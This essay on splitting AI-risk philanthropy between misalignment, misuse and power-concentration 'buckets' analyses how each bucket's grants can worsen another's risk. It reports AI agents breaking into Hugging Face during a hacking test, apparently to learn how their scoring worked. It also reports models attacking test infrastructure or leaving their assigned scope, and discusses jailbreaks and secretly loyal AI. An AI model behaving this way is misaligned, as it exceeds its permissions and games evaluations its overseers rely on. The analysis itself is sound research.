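# Bargaining between worldview buckets whose interventions conflict: misalignment, misuse and power concentration

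## Worldview buckets and the three AI risk priorities

A philanthropic funder practises worldview diversification when it cannot settle which of several outlooks on doing good is right and so puts substantial money behind each. The best-known example is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder and adviser that has worked this way since at least 2016. A worldview here is a set of moral and empirical assumptions that favours one kind of giving and that nobody can easily prove or refute. A bucket is the share of the budget reserved for one worldview. Bucket autonomy is the right of the people who run a bucket to spend it on whatever their worldview ranks highest, without the consent of those who run the other buckets.

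Dividing money between worldview buckets causes little trouble when their projects don't affect one another, as with a campaign against hen cages and a laboratory that studies pandemics. Conflicts are more likely in work on AI risk. A funder may divide its money between misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended), misuse (people who use AI to cause serious harm) and power concentration (a small group that gains lasting and unaccountable control through AI), and a project that reduces one of these problems can make another worse. To deal with such conflicts, delegates for each view could bargain in a "moral parliament", buckets could hold vetoes over one another's projects, one bucket could pay another to change course, or all of them could agree on a project that none of them ranks first. Whether any of these is better than letting the buckets act independently depends first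 on why a funder would want buckets.

### Why divide the money

The case for worldview buckets begins with comparisons that more research does not settle. In 2016 Open Philanthropy compared giving to GiveWell's top charity with funding corporate campaigns against cages. GiveWell estimated that its top charity could buy a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar, which Open Philanthropy roughly converted into one hen-year of life for each cent. If a hen's year counts as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If it counts a hundredth as much, they do 100 times as much good, and if hens do not matter, they do none. As Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* argues, the ranking of causes depends almost entirely on the moral assumption and hardly at all on new data.

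A funder could weight each view by its credence, the probability it gives to that view being right, and add up the results, but the answer depends on the choice of unit. Suppose a funder has a credence of one half in each of two views, one on which a hen's life is worth 0.01 of a human life and one on which it is worth nothing. If the human life is fixed at 1, the hen's expected worth is 0.005, and the campaigns are better by a factor of 50. If the hen's life is fixed at 1 instead, a human life is worth 100 on the first view and an astronomical number on the second. The average is then astronomical too, so the same facts and credences now favor helping people. Coefficient Giving calls such worldviews incommensurable, meaning that they share no obvious scale, and regards this as the most compelling reason to diversify, though it concedes that the philosophical position is controversial.

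Diminishing returns are a reason to split a budget across worldviews even if their values are commensurable. Open Philanthropy's rough guess in 2016 was that ten times the money, in a cause such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, would do only about twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and that a tenth of the budget buys 5 units of good under the best of them and 1 unit under each of the other nine. Spending everything on the best one buys 2 × 5 = 10 units, while an even split buys 5 + 9 = 14. With these returns, the even split does more good unless the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. But this calculation requires a common unit of good, which is incompatible with the first argument, so a funder can keep both arguments available but can't rely on both at once.

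The third argument is about what people with different values would agree to behind a veil of ignorance, before any of them knew how much money each would control. They might agree that whoever ends up far richer will give some money to the others' causes, up to the point where returns fall off. Under the same guess about returns, the rich party gives up at most about half of the good it could have done by its own values, and the poorer parties gain enormously. A funder torn between worldviews can follow the agreement that people holding those worldviews would have made. The appeal of this agreement depends on the guess about returns, however. Open Philanthropy noted that cash transfers to very poor people show little sign of diminishing returns, and a party devoted to those would lose far more by sharing.

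Option value is the most practical of the reasons. When a funder's beliefs about worldviews change, it can move quickly if it already has staff, contacts and experience in several fields. Coefficient Giving says its own views have shifted a good deal over the past decade.

Coefficient Giving acknowledges an objection to hedging between worldviews. With perfect information, one worldview would probably turn out far better than the rest, and a philanthropist, unlike an investor, doesn't need to hedge against bankruptcy. The reply is that picking the best worldview would take judgements about values that nobody can make with confidence. This reply persuades only someone who accepts a fair amount of incommensurability between worldviews, because if one were a hundred times better than another, that lead would outweigh the argument from diminishing returns. Coefficient Giving also thinks that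 small donors, and donors with firm convictions, can sensibly stay within one area.

### From credences to shares

Coefficient Giving now works with four worldviews. Under Global Health and Wellbeing, it seeks measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people. Under Global Catastrophic Risk, it tries to prevent unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently curtail humanity's potential. Scientific and Technological Progress relies on improvements that compound, and the Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern to animals. In 2018, when the organization, then called Open Philanthropy, first described dividing its capital into buckets, it distinguished a long-termist worldview from two near-termist ones, only one of which included animals. It expected the long-termist buckets to receive at least half of all capital and a bucket for "straightforward charity" to receive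 about a tenth.

The crudest way to size the buckets is to give each worldview an equal share. According to Open Philanthropy's 2018 account, a better way is to make each share proportional to something like the probability that the funder would endorse that worldview after long reflection. Two corrections complicate this rule.

The first concerns stakes. Suppose worldview A has a credence of 80 per cent and worldview B has 20 per cent, but B's opportunities, if B is right, are a thousand times as good. If money were divided in proportion to credence times stakes, B would get 99.6 per cent. Open Philanthropy expected to shift its allocation in that direction, but to stay well short of that share.

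The other correction is for deals between worldviews, which may want to trade if they resemble agents with goals of their own. For example, a long-termist bucket might receive extra money if the risk of civilisational collapse within a century turned out to be above one agreed level, and give up money if it turned out to be below another. Open Philanthropy did not settle how far to treat worldviews as agents and how far to treat them as ordinary beliefs with probabilities. Coefficient Giving now says it generally allocates money by how credible it finds each worldview overall, and does not claim to have a precise formula.

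In a hypothetical example, a funder with $100 million for AI risk has 50 per cent credence that misalignment most deserves the money, 30 per cent that misuse does and 20 per cent that power concentration does. Under the plain rule, the misalignment bucket receives $50 million, misuse $30 million and power concentration $20 million.

After that, each bucket makes its own decisions. Under the 2018 plan, each was to have its own standards for judging grants and its own test of whether to spend now or save. This autonomy respects the buckets' worldviews, and it is also practical. The specialist who investigated a grant has most of the knowledge about it, and a funder that compared every grant with every alternative in every other field would get little done. So in the illustrative example, the power concentration team may spend its $20 million on whatever it thinks best, and the misalignment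 team, with more than twice the money, has no say in it.

### Misalignment, misuse and power concentration

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, also investigated the breach. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, which runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That is a large sum for the field. The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, typically gives a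 project between £50,000 and £1 million from a pool of more than £27 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

Misuse means that people use AI to cause serious harm. For example, someone could work out how to build a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help, then order the DNA for it by post. SecureDNA, a project that screens orders for synthetic DNA, tries to stop such orders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a recommended grant of $1.5 million for SecureDNA.

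Power concentration means that a small group gains lasting and unaccountable control through AI. Watching, censoring and policing a whole population has always taken thousands of officials, some of whom may refuse, but a ruler with capable AI systems needs far fewer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* calls AI a force-multiplier for those who wish to control others. Funding against this risk often tries to spread capability more widely. Foresight Institute, in its 2026 call for proposals *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, worries that the AI industry centralises computing power, talent and decisions, and it responds with a decentralised network, with hubs in San Francisco and Berlin that offer researchers grants, office space and computing.

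Misuse and power concentration overlap, since a leader who seizes power with AI is also using AI to cause serious harm. It makes sense to count the seizure as power concentration and keep misuse for cases like the virus, because the distinctive harm of a seizure is lasting, unaccountable control.

Coefficient Giving's worldviews are much broader than these three priorities, which all fit inside one of them, Global Catastrophic Risk. Giving each priority its own bucket therefore applies the method at a finer level than its inventors had in mind, and the reasons for using buckets do not all apply equally well at that level. Diminishing returns and option value still apply with little change, because each field has a limited stock of good projects and needs specialists who take years to train.

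The AI risk priorities are only partly incommensurable. Someone who puts misalignment first and someone who puts misuse first may both want to avoid catastrophe but disagree about which catastrophe is likelier. Evidence can shift that kind of disagreement, as the Hugging Face breach presumably did. Disagreement about power concentration looks more like a dispute about values. If one person thinks a permanent tyranny would be nearly as bad as extinction and another thinks people who are still alive can recover from almost anything, incident reports won't settle their disagreement. The case for separate AI risk buckets is therefore more practical than the case for the original buckets, which affects whether the buckets should bargain or the funder should combine its beliefs into one estimate.

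### How funders divide AI risk money in practice

Most funders divide the field by type of work or subject rather than by risk. My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, a listing for grant seekers, gives that fund's areas as technical safety research, governance and policy, and capacity building. Any of these can serve any of the three priorities. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* likewise names technical safety and governance as the new fund's main concerns. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, came closer to a division by risk in its preamble, which gave malicious misuse and loss of control, but not power concentration, as examples of how AI could cause a catastrophe. But it then sorted applications into six subject areas, such as law, company policy and international governance,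 with first grants usually between $200,000 and $2 million a year.

A smaller scheme separates misuse from misalignment fairly cleanly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service and has separate headings for "making models safer to open" and "understanding alignment failure modes". Work under the first heading aims to counter misuse by improving a model's defensive skills more than its offensive ones.

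The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, has the closest thing to worldview buckets. Since 2024 its main grant round has had three tracks, each with its own evaluators, called Recommenders. The Freedom Track is about how to avoid "concentrations of authority". The Fairness Track is about how AI can empower the disempowered, and *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) lists resistance to monopolistic practices in AI development among the track's objectives. Both tracks therefore deal with power concentration. The Main Track covers everything, including the risk of extinction from AI, which Shapira, a Main Track Recommender in 2026, describes as Tallinn's first priority. No track is devoted solely to misuse or to misalignment.

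| Track | Recommenders | 2024 result (estimate beforehand) | 2025 result (estimate beforehand) | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $11.78m ($3m–10m) | $14.97m ($6m–12m) | $10m–20m |
| Freedom | 3 | $3.29m ($1m–3m) | $13.99m ($2m–4m) | $2m–4m |
| Fairness | 3 | $2.26m ($1m–3m) | $1.8m ($2m–4m) | $2m–4m |
| Average of all Recommenders | simulated | $1.69m | $3.58m | – |

The fund's reason for separate tracks resembles the case for buckets. *S-Process Tracks* argues that some values attract mainly left-leaning or right-leaning champions at a given time, and that a panel that works by consensus will under-represent them even if everyone would benefit. So for each value, the fund appoints reviewers who believe in it.

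The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules are looser than bucket autonomy, however. Recommenders on every track can evaluate every eligible application in the main round. They state how much they value each additional dollar to each applicant, and Tallinn states in the same way how much he values deferring to each Recommender. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the blogger thezvi (2026) explains that the parties then take turns giving to the best opportunity left on their own lists. A track's share therefore depends on Tallinn's valuations, and no fixed credence caps it. In 2025 the Freedom Track's Recommenders directed about 41 per cent of the total, up from 17 per cent the year before.

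That money did not go mainly to projects about freedom either. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, applications aimed at freedom alone received $1.11 million in 2025, and those aimed at neither freedom nor fairness received $18.91 million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its work on misalignment, got $1,561,000 of its $1,607,000 from the Freedom Track. Two of that year's Main Track Recommenders lead the institute, which may explain part of the imbalance, but the fund also notes that Recommenders crossed track boundaries substantially. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside tally of the 89 organisations in the round, puts 86 per cent of the money under a single AI heading and 7 per cent under "bio".

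The fund does protect autonomy in one respect. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the process favours grants that at least one Recommender is excited about over grants that all of them like. A Recommender who objects to a grant can publicly disendorse it, but this does not block it. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute received two disendorsements and was still recommended for $119,000, all of it from the Freedom Track.

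## How work on one AI risk can worsen another

Work funded by one AI risk bucket could worsen another bucket's risk in at least three ways. Techniques that make an AI system follow instructions also help people who give it harmful instructions. Merging rival AI projects could slow a dangerous race, but it would leave a single project with enormous power. Restricting access to the most capable models to keep them from criminals also keeps them from nearly everyone else. The case for these conflicts rests more on argument than on measurement, and there are good reasons to doubt that any of them is as severe as it seems.

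### Alignment research and misuse

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) ask what would follow if researchers aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at virtually every kind of thinking. A misaligned AGI may try to seize power, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal. Aligning it would make it do what its operators want, including those operators who want terrible things.

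Alignment research can raise the risk of power concentration by making AGI easier to control. A would-be dictator has little use for a badly misaligned AGI, because nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that doesn't follow instructions. Alignment research makes the system predictable and useful, and the same methods work for anyone with enough access to apply them, whatever they want the system to do.

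The access a person needs depends on the technique, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat users and designers separately. Users reach a model through the company's service. They usually can't retrain it, but they can try "jailbreaks", prompts that get around its safeguards. Designers can change the model itself. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the answers they prefer. Another is representation engineering, which inserts patterns into the model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest or less honest. Outsiders can change the model in these ways only if the developer has published it or a thief has stolen it.

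Part of the danger from users comes from companies training their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model a better source of dangerous instructions, and harmlessness training has to hold it back. Jailbreaks exploit the tension between these aims, and a small amount of further training can undo the safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model with little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous to begin with. They quote the 2022 paper "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which concedes that its method, in which an AI gives the feedback instead of a person, makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

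Evidence that chatbots help users do catastrophic harm was mixed when the paper appeared. An early study suggested that language models might make dangerous pathogens easier to access. Two later studies had people plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. But by 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting signs that their newer models gave users real help.

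Misuse by designers is the more straightforward scenario. Designers have the skill to give an AGI new goals, and a malevolent government or company could force them to do it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count a seizure of power by the people who control an AI as misuse, so in the tradeoff they describe, alignment work conflicts with the power concentration bucket as well as the misuse bucket.

The risk also depends on whether alignment is static or dynamic. A statically aligned system keeps the goals certain people had at one moment, even if those people later change their minds. A dynamically aligned system changes along with them. For example, if a government that believes in free elections later decides to cancel them, a system dynamically aligned with it would help, but one statically aligned with its earlier goals would not. Static alignment makes long schemes harder to carry out,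 but it can turn into misalignment as people's goals change, even for good reasons. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not claim to know which form current techniques produce. Training a model to follow any instruction seems to produce dynamic alignment, while training it on a fixed set of preferences seems to produce static alignment.

One objection is that researchers could align an AI with every being whose interests matter morally, leaving no outsiders for it to harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this defeats the purely conceptual argument that alignment raises misuse risk by definition. They reply that in practice users and designers can overwrite the system's original goals.

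A better reason for doubt is that a developer can train a model to respect limits and refuse criminals at the same time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, refused 91.5 per cent of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra improved on both misuse and misalignment.

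The model that followed in November is less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a version of Astra that finds exploitable software flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Without its usual safety instructions, it went outside that scope in 0.07 per cent of graded runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. It also exploited 48.5 per cent of the flaws in one of OpenAI's tests, up from 32.1 per cent. Keeping to its operator's limits makes a hacking tool safer when a bank's security team uses it, but also makes it a better weapon for a criminal gang. OpenAI offered the model to only a small number of approved customers at first because it was concerned about misuse, as Shao reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026).

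An AGI with its own firm goal of resisting misuse might refuse to serve a gang. But most people want an assistant that does as they ask, and safety researchers often want an AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct its goals. Anyone who gains control of a corrigible system, including a gang, can also give it new goals.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the relation between the two risks a "context-dependent tradeoff" and say the matter is "necessarily speculative". They looked at only a few techniques, and they don't think a rise in misuse risk would by itself justify giving up on alignment. Some safety work may avoid the problem. Robustness research, for example, is meant to keep a model's behaviour stable on unusual or hostile inputs, and doesn't lead to misuse as directly. The paper therefore does not show that a misalignment bucket's grants do more harm than good, but it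 gives funders reason to ask, for each grant, who could use a new technique and what access they would need.

### A single Western AGI project

A funder can pay for policy research and advocacy that make a merger of AI projects more or less likely, though the merger itself is a far bigger decision than a research grant. Forethought, a research organisation, considered such a merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a rough note from 2024 that it updated in March 2025.

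A single project appeals to someone worried about misalignment because it would have no Western competitor to beat. Rival companies have an incentive to move fast and neglect safety. A project without such rivals could spend longer on safety and might pause at the crucial time between human-level and superintelligent AI. It might also be harder to steal from, which would reduce misuse. But it would have far more power than any one company has in a competitive field.

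Forethought expects that merging Western AI companies into one project would reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by a lot. Regulation could slow competing companies without merging them, and teams inside one project might still race each other. Competition also has good effects, because companies scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

The effect on the race with China could go either way. If the US pooled its computing power, it might build a bigger lead and have more time to pause later. But China might centralise its own projects in response, or try to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to stop development at the crucial time, even with a comfortable lead.

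The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to spend on protecting them, and the government would probably help. It would also be a more tempting target, so serious attacks might come earlier. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings for spies to target than several smaller projects combined. Forethought tentatively thinks a merger would protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive.

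The effect on power concentration is clearer. Rival companies employ people with the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models, whereas a single project could keep its best model to itself. And because a government has limited attention, it would probably be more closely involved with one project than with each of several. These differences make a coup more likely with a single project. A small group could more easily make an AI secretly loyal to them, because few outsiders would have the skill to find out.

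Forethought concludes that centralising is "probably net bad" because of the risk of power concentration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. The conclusion depends partly on the probability of a misalignment catastrophe, which Forethought puts below 10 per cent. It says many people's estimates are higher, and it has not modelled how the two risks compare. Centralising might be reasonable for a misalignment bucket based on a much higher estimate.

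The misalignment bucket might also have no reason to want the merger. Forethought doubts that a merger would do much to prevent an AI takeover, because China would probably speed up. If that is right, the misalignment and power concentration buckets should both oppose the merger, so they don't conflict here. The conflict depends on a disagreement about how China and Western regulators would behave, which better evidence could partly settle.

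Supporters of a merger can answer that a well-designed project need not concentrate much power. It could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. The law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in media companies, and could require it to be open about its capabilities and risks. Forethought replies that these safeguards would be matters of policy, which a monopoly could ignore once it was powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors has to sell access or lose customers. This is a strong reply unless someone can describe a safeguard that would still bind the project once it had become that powerful, and Forethought had not seen a convincing one.

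Some supporters also argue that a merger is coming anyway, so people should shape it early. Forethought agrees that rising training costs will push towards fewer projects, but not necessarily towards one. If AGI earns more than double what it costs to train, the market can support two projects. A government that wants to be closely involved for national security can sign defence contracts with private companies instead of merging them.

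### Restricted access and wide distribution

Power can concentrate without a merger if a few companies keep their best models to themselves. Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, describes a tension between control and distribution. People who fear misuse want to limit the best models to governments or trusted users, keep some research secret and restrict the publication of models. Those who fear power concentration want wide access and more openness about how governments and AI companies use the technology. Barak, who is affiliated with OpenAI and Harvard but writes in a personal capacity, thinks neither extreme is likely to end well.

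Restricting access to AI models can do harm because the people who keep access gain an advantage over everyone who loses it. Barak worries that legislatures and courts have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI, and may be unable to check a government that uses it to act faster. He wants oversight bodies, journalists and citizens to have strong AI so that they can monitor the people in power. A rule that keeps a model from criminals may also keep it from these groups.

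How much misuse the wide distribution of AI would cause depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In cybersecurity, Barak expects defenders to benefit more, because cheaper programming lowers the cost of fixing bugs, and even a small business could have a virtual security team on duty all night. But attackers may adopt new tools sooner, which could make security worse in the short run. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he thinks limits on what models will answer could allow time for better vaccines, earlier detection of outbreaks and stricter checks on DNA orders. In general, he wants restrictions to be narrow and to address measurable risks.

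Barak also thinks that monitoring can deter people whom refusals do not. A North Korean intelligence officer who risks only a refusal may as well try an American model, but he will think harder if a query could expose his whole operation. Monitoring works against the aims of the power concentration bucket, however, because it requires a record of what people ask, and Barak regards privacy as one of the strongest protections against totalitarianism. He proposes that AI systems with strict instructions read the records, with no human access and firm limits on how long anyone keeps the data.

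A pause in AI development, which many people support as protection against misalignment, could also concentrate power. Inspectors intrusive enough to verify a pause could gain a good deal of power, and a freeze might protect the companies already in the lead. Barak was pleased that one proposal, *AI 2040 Plan A* from the AI Futures Project, also calls for broad use of AI and complete openness about research.

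Barak's argument for continuing to release powerful models is weaker. He argues that if AI is reliable enough for national security work or for training its own successor, developers should also be able to make it safe enough for the public. But public release requires more than reliability, because some members of the public will ask the model for help with a virus, which an official with a security clearance is unlikely to do. Barak acknowledges that the two settings face different attacks, but answers that closed settings offer more chances for failures to go unnoticed.

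Open-weight models are the most disputed case. Their developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and alter them. *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, a Hindustan Times editorial, supports these models but notes that developers cannot recall the weights or add safeguards after release. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider publishing the weights the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, because anyone can then reverse a model's safety training. They also think it helps with misalignment and power concentration, because researchers with little money can use published models to study alignment and powerful AI is less likely to stay in a few hands.

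On 24 July 2026, 25 technology companies, investors and foundations, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. According to The News' *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*, the signatories argued that limits would stifle competition and drive innovation overseas, and that outside researchers can find weaknesses in open models and build safeguards for them. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to a Microsoft count reported in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

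Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. He worried that powerful models could help with cyberattacks or biological attacks and could have serious alignment problems. He proposed banning the sale of advanced chips to Chinese AI companies and industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. He also favours mandatory safety testing. The two sides therefore disagree less about harmless models than about what governments should do once a model might be dangerous.

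Both positions may reflect commercial interests as well as judgements about risk. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI face price pressure from cheaper Chinese ones. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI, which signed the letter later, was privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models.

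It is also unclear how much a restriction could achieve. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), so a limit on American developers would leave them available. Hedlin wants the US to build safer open models. The White House reportedly preferred banning particular models to a blanket ban. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. In November 2026, Meyers was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a government could implement a ban on open weights at all.

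A company that keeps its weights private can grant access by degrees. OpenAI did this with Astra in September 2026, after concluding that the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Selected businesses got it first, and developers and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*). But OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). In April, Anthropic had announced that only a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies would get its Mythos Preview model (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

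OpenAI admits other security professionals through its Daybreak programme. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, the Daybreak Blue tier offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained for authorised hacking. OpenAI reports, in figures TechRadar could not verify, that GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent of typical requests from defenders in ordinary use and 2 per cent under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, on the Red tier, completed 95 per cent.

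OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November and planned to extend it to the rest of the tier over the following weeks. On the same day, it opened the older, weaker GPT-5.6 Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. OpenAI also backed a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with little money.

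These restrictions may hinder legitimate users more than attackers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models without guardrails. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction for legitimate users than it ultimately wants. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. If that gap persists, restricting the closed models delays attackers by less than a year.

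A delay of a few months can still be useful, because it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. It sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. Once a flaw is fixed, attackers can't use it on updated systems. Outsiders had done little to verify these results by the time of the release.

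Someone focused on misuse therefore has reason to want wide access for defenders as well as limits on attackers, which brings the misuse bucket closer to the power concentration bucket. It is harder to settle who decides which people count as defenders. Under Daybreak, OpenAI decides, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Someone worried about power concentration would see a private company choosing who may hold the strongest hacking tools as part of the problem, even if the company chose carefully.

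### Direct opposition, side effects and indivisible choices

None of these writers discusses worldview buckets, but their arguments point to three kinds of conflict that a funder would need to handle differently.

Disputes over access to AI models come closest to putting two buckets in direct opposition. If the misuse bucket pays for a campaign to restrict open weights and the power concentration bucket pays for one to protect them, each campaign succeeds only as far as the other fails. But access can be granted in degrees, so the buckets can negotiate. They could agree that the public should get most of a model's functions immediately and the dangerous ones only after defenders have had them for six months.

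Alignment work can worsen misuse as a side effect, but misuse work usually does no comparable harm to alignment. A misalignment team with a new steering technique, for example, would prefer a version that didn't help criminals. The misuse bucket has no matching harm that it could offer to stop in return, so it needs another way to persuade the team to change course. Misuse work can sometimes harm alignment too. If the misuse bucket gets open weights restricted, independent alignment researchers lose models to study. A system robust enough to resist criminals may also resist correction if its designers chose its goals badly.

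Whether to merge the West's AGI projects is an indivisible choice, meaning that its options can't be split in proportion to credence. The funder in the illustrative example has 20 per cent credence in power concentration as the top priority, but it can't ask a government to undo 20 per cent of a merger. It would need a vote among its buckets or a lottery to decide which option to support. Forethought suggests an intermediate design in which a central project does only the initial training and the safety tests, and shares models close to its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could stay independent but need a central body's approval to train much more capable systems. A government would still have to pick one arrangement, but the buckets might find it easier to agree on one of these than on a monopoly or an unregulated race. Forethought thinks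 the difference between good and bad versions of an arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

Releasing a model's weights is partly a case of direct opposition between the misuse and power concentration buckets and partly an indivisible choice. OpenAI can widen or withdraw access to Astra at any time, so two buckets that disagreed about such a model could revise their agreement as evidence came in. But publishing weights is irreversible. The misuse bucket would have to reach a deal before the release, because the power concentration bucket would have nothing left to concede afterwards.

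## What happens when each bucket spends as it likes

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe a donor, Jane, who is unsure whether she should fund deworming pills for distant children or soup kitchens near home. They think she should divide her fortune according to her credence in each view, a rule they call Proportionality. They add that the rule is attractive here partly because soup kitchens neither help nor hinder deworming. When projects interfere with one another, as they often do in AI risk, buckets that each do their best can end up with a result they all consider worse than another they could have had.

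### Two donations that cancel out

Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the problem with a case they call Procreation. Jane is about to give away her life savings and has equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. Total utilitarianism implies that she should bring about as much happiness as possible, including by creating happy people. Anti-natalism holds that creating people harms them terribly, even if their lives are happy on balance. She can fund a fertility programme that would lead to two more births, a contraception programme that would prevent two pregnancies, or the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets. Bed nets are good according to both theories, but total utilitarianism ranks the fertility programme higher and anti-natalism ranks the contraception programme higher.

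Suppose Jane gives a share *f* of her money to fertility, *c* to contraception and *m* to bed nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues use these formulas for the value of the result:

- Total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*
- Anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

If half of the money is allocated to each theory and spent on the option that theory ranks highest, both formulas give 5 − 5 = 0, the same as if Jane had given nothing. If all the money goes to bed nets, both give 3.

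Neither side can reach the better result alone. If the utilitarian side funds bed nets while the anti-natalist side still funds contraception, the utilitarian value is −5 + 1.5 = −3.5, which is worse than the 0 from funding fertility. If the anti-natalist side has already switched to bed nets, the utilitarian value is 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 if the utilitarian side funds fertility and only 3 if it funds bed nets too. Fertility is the better choice for the utilitarian side whatever the other side does, and contraception is the better choice for the anti-natalist side for the same reason. This would hold for any total value between 0 and 10 from both sides funding bed nets.

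Kaczmarek and colleagues call this an Each-We Dilemma, a term they take from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Each party does the best it can for its own aims, and together they achieve less of those aims than they could have. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most familiar example, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would spend less time in prison if neither confessed. In Procreation, nobody is selfish or mistaken about the facts, but money is still wasted because the two parties sincerely hold different moral theories.

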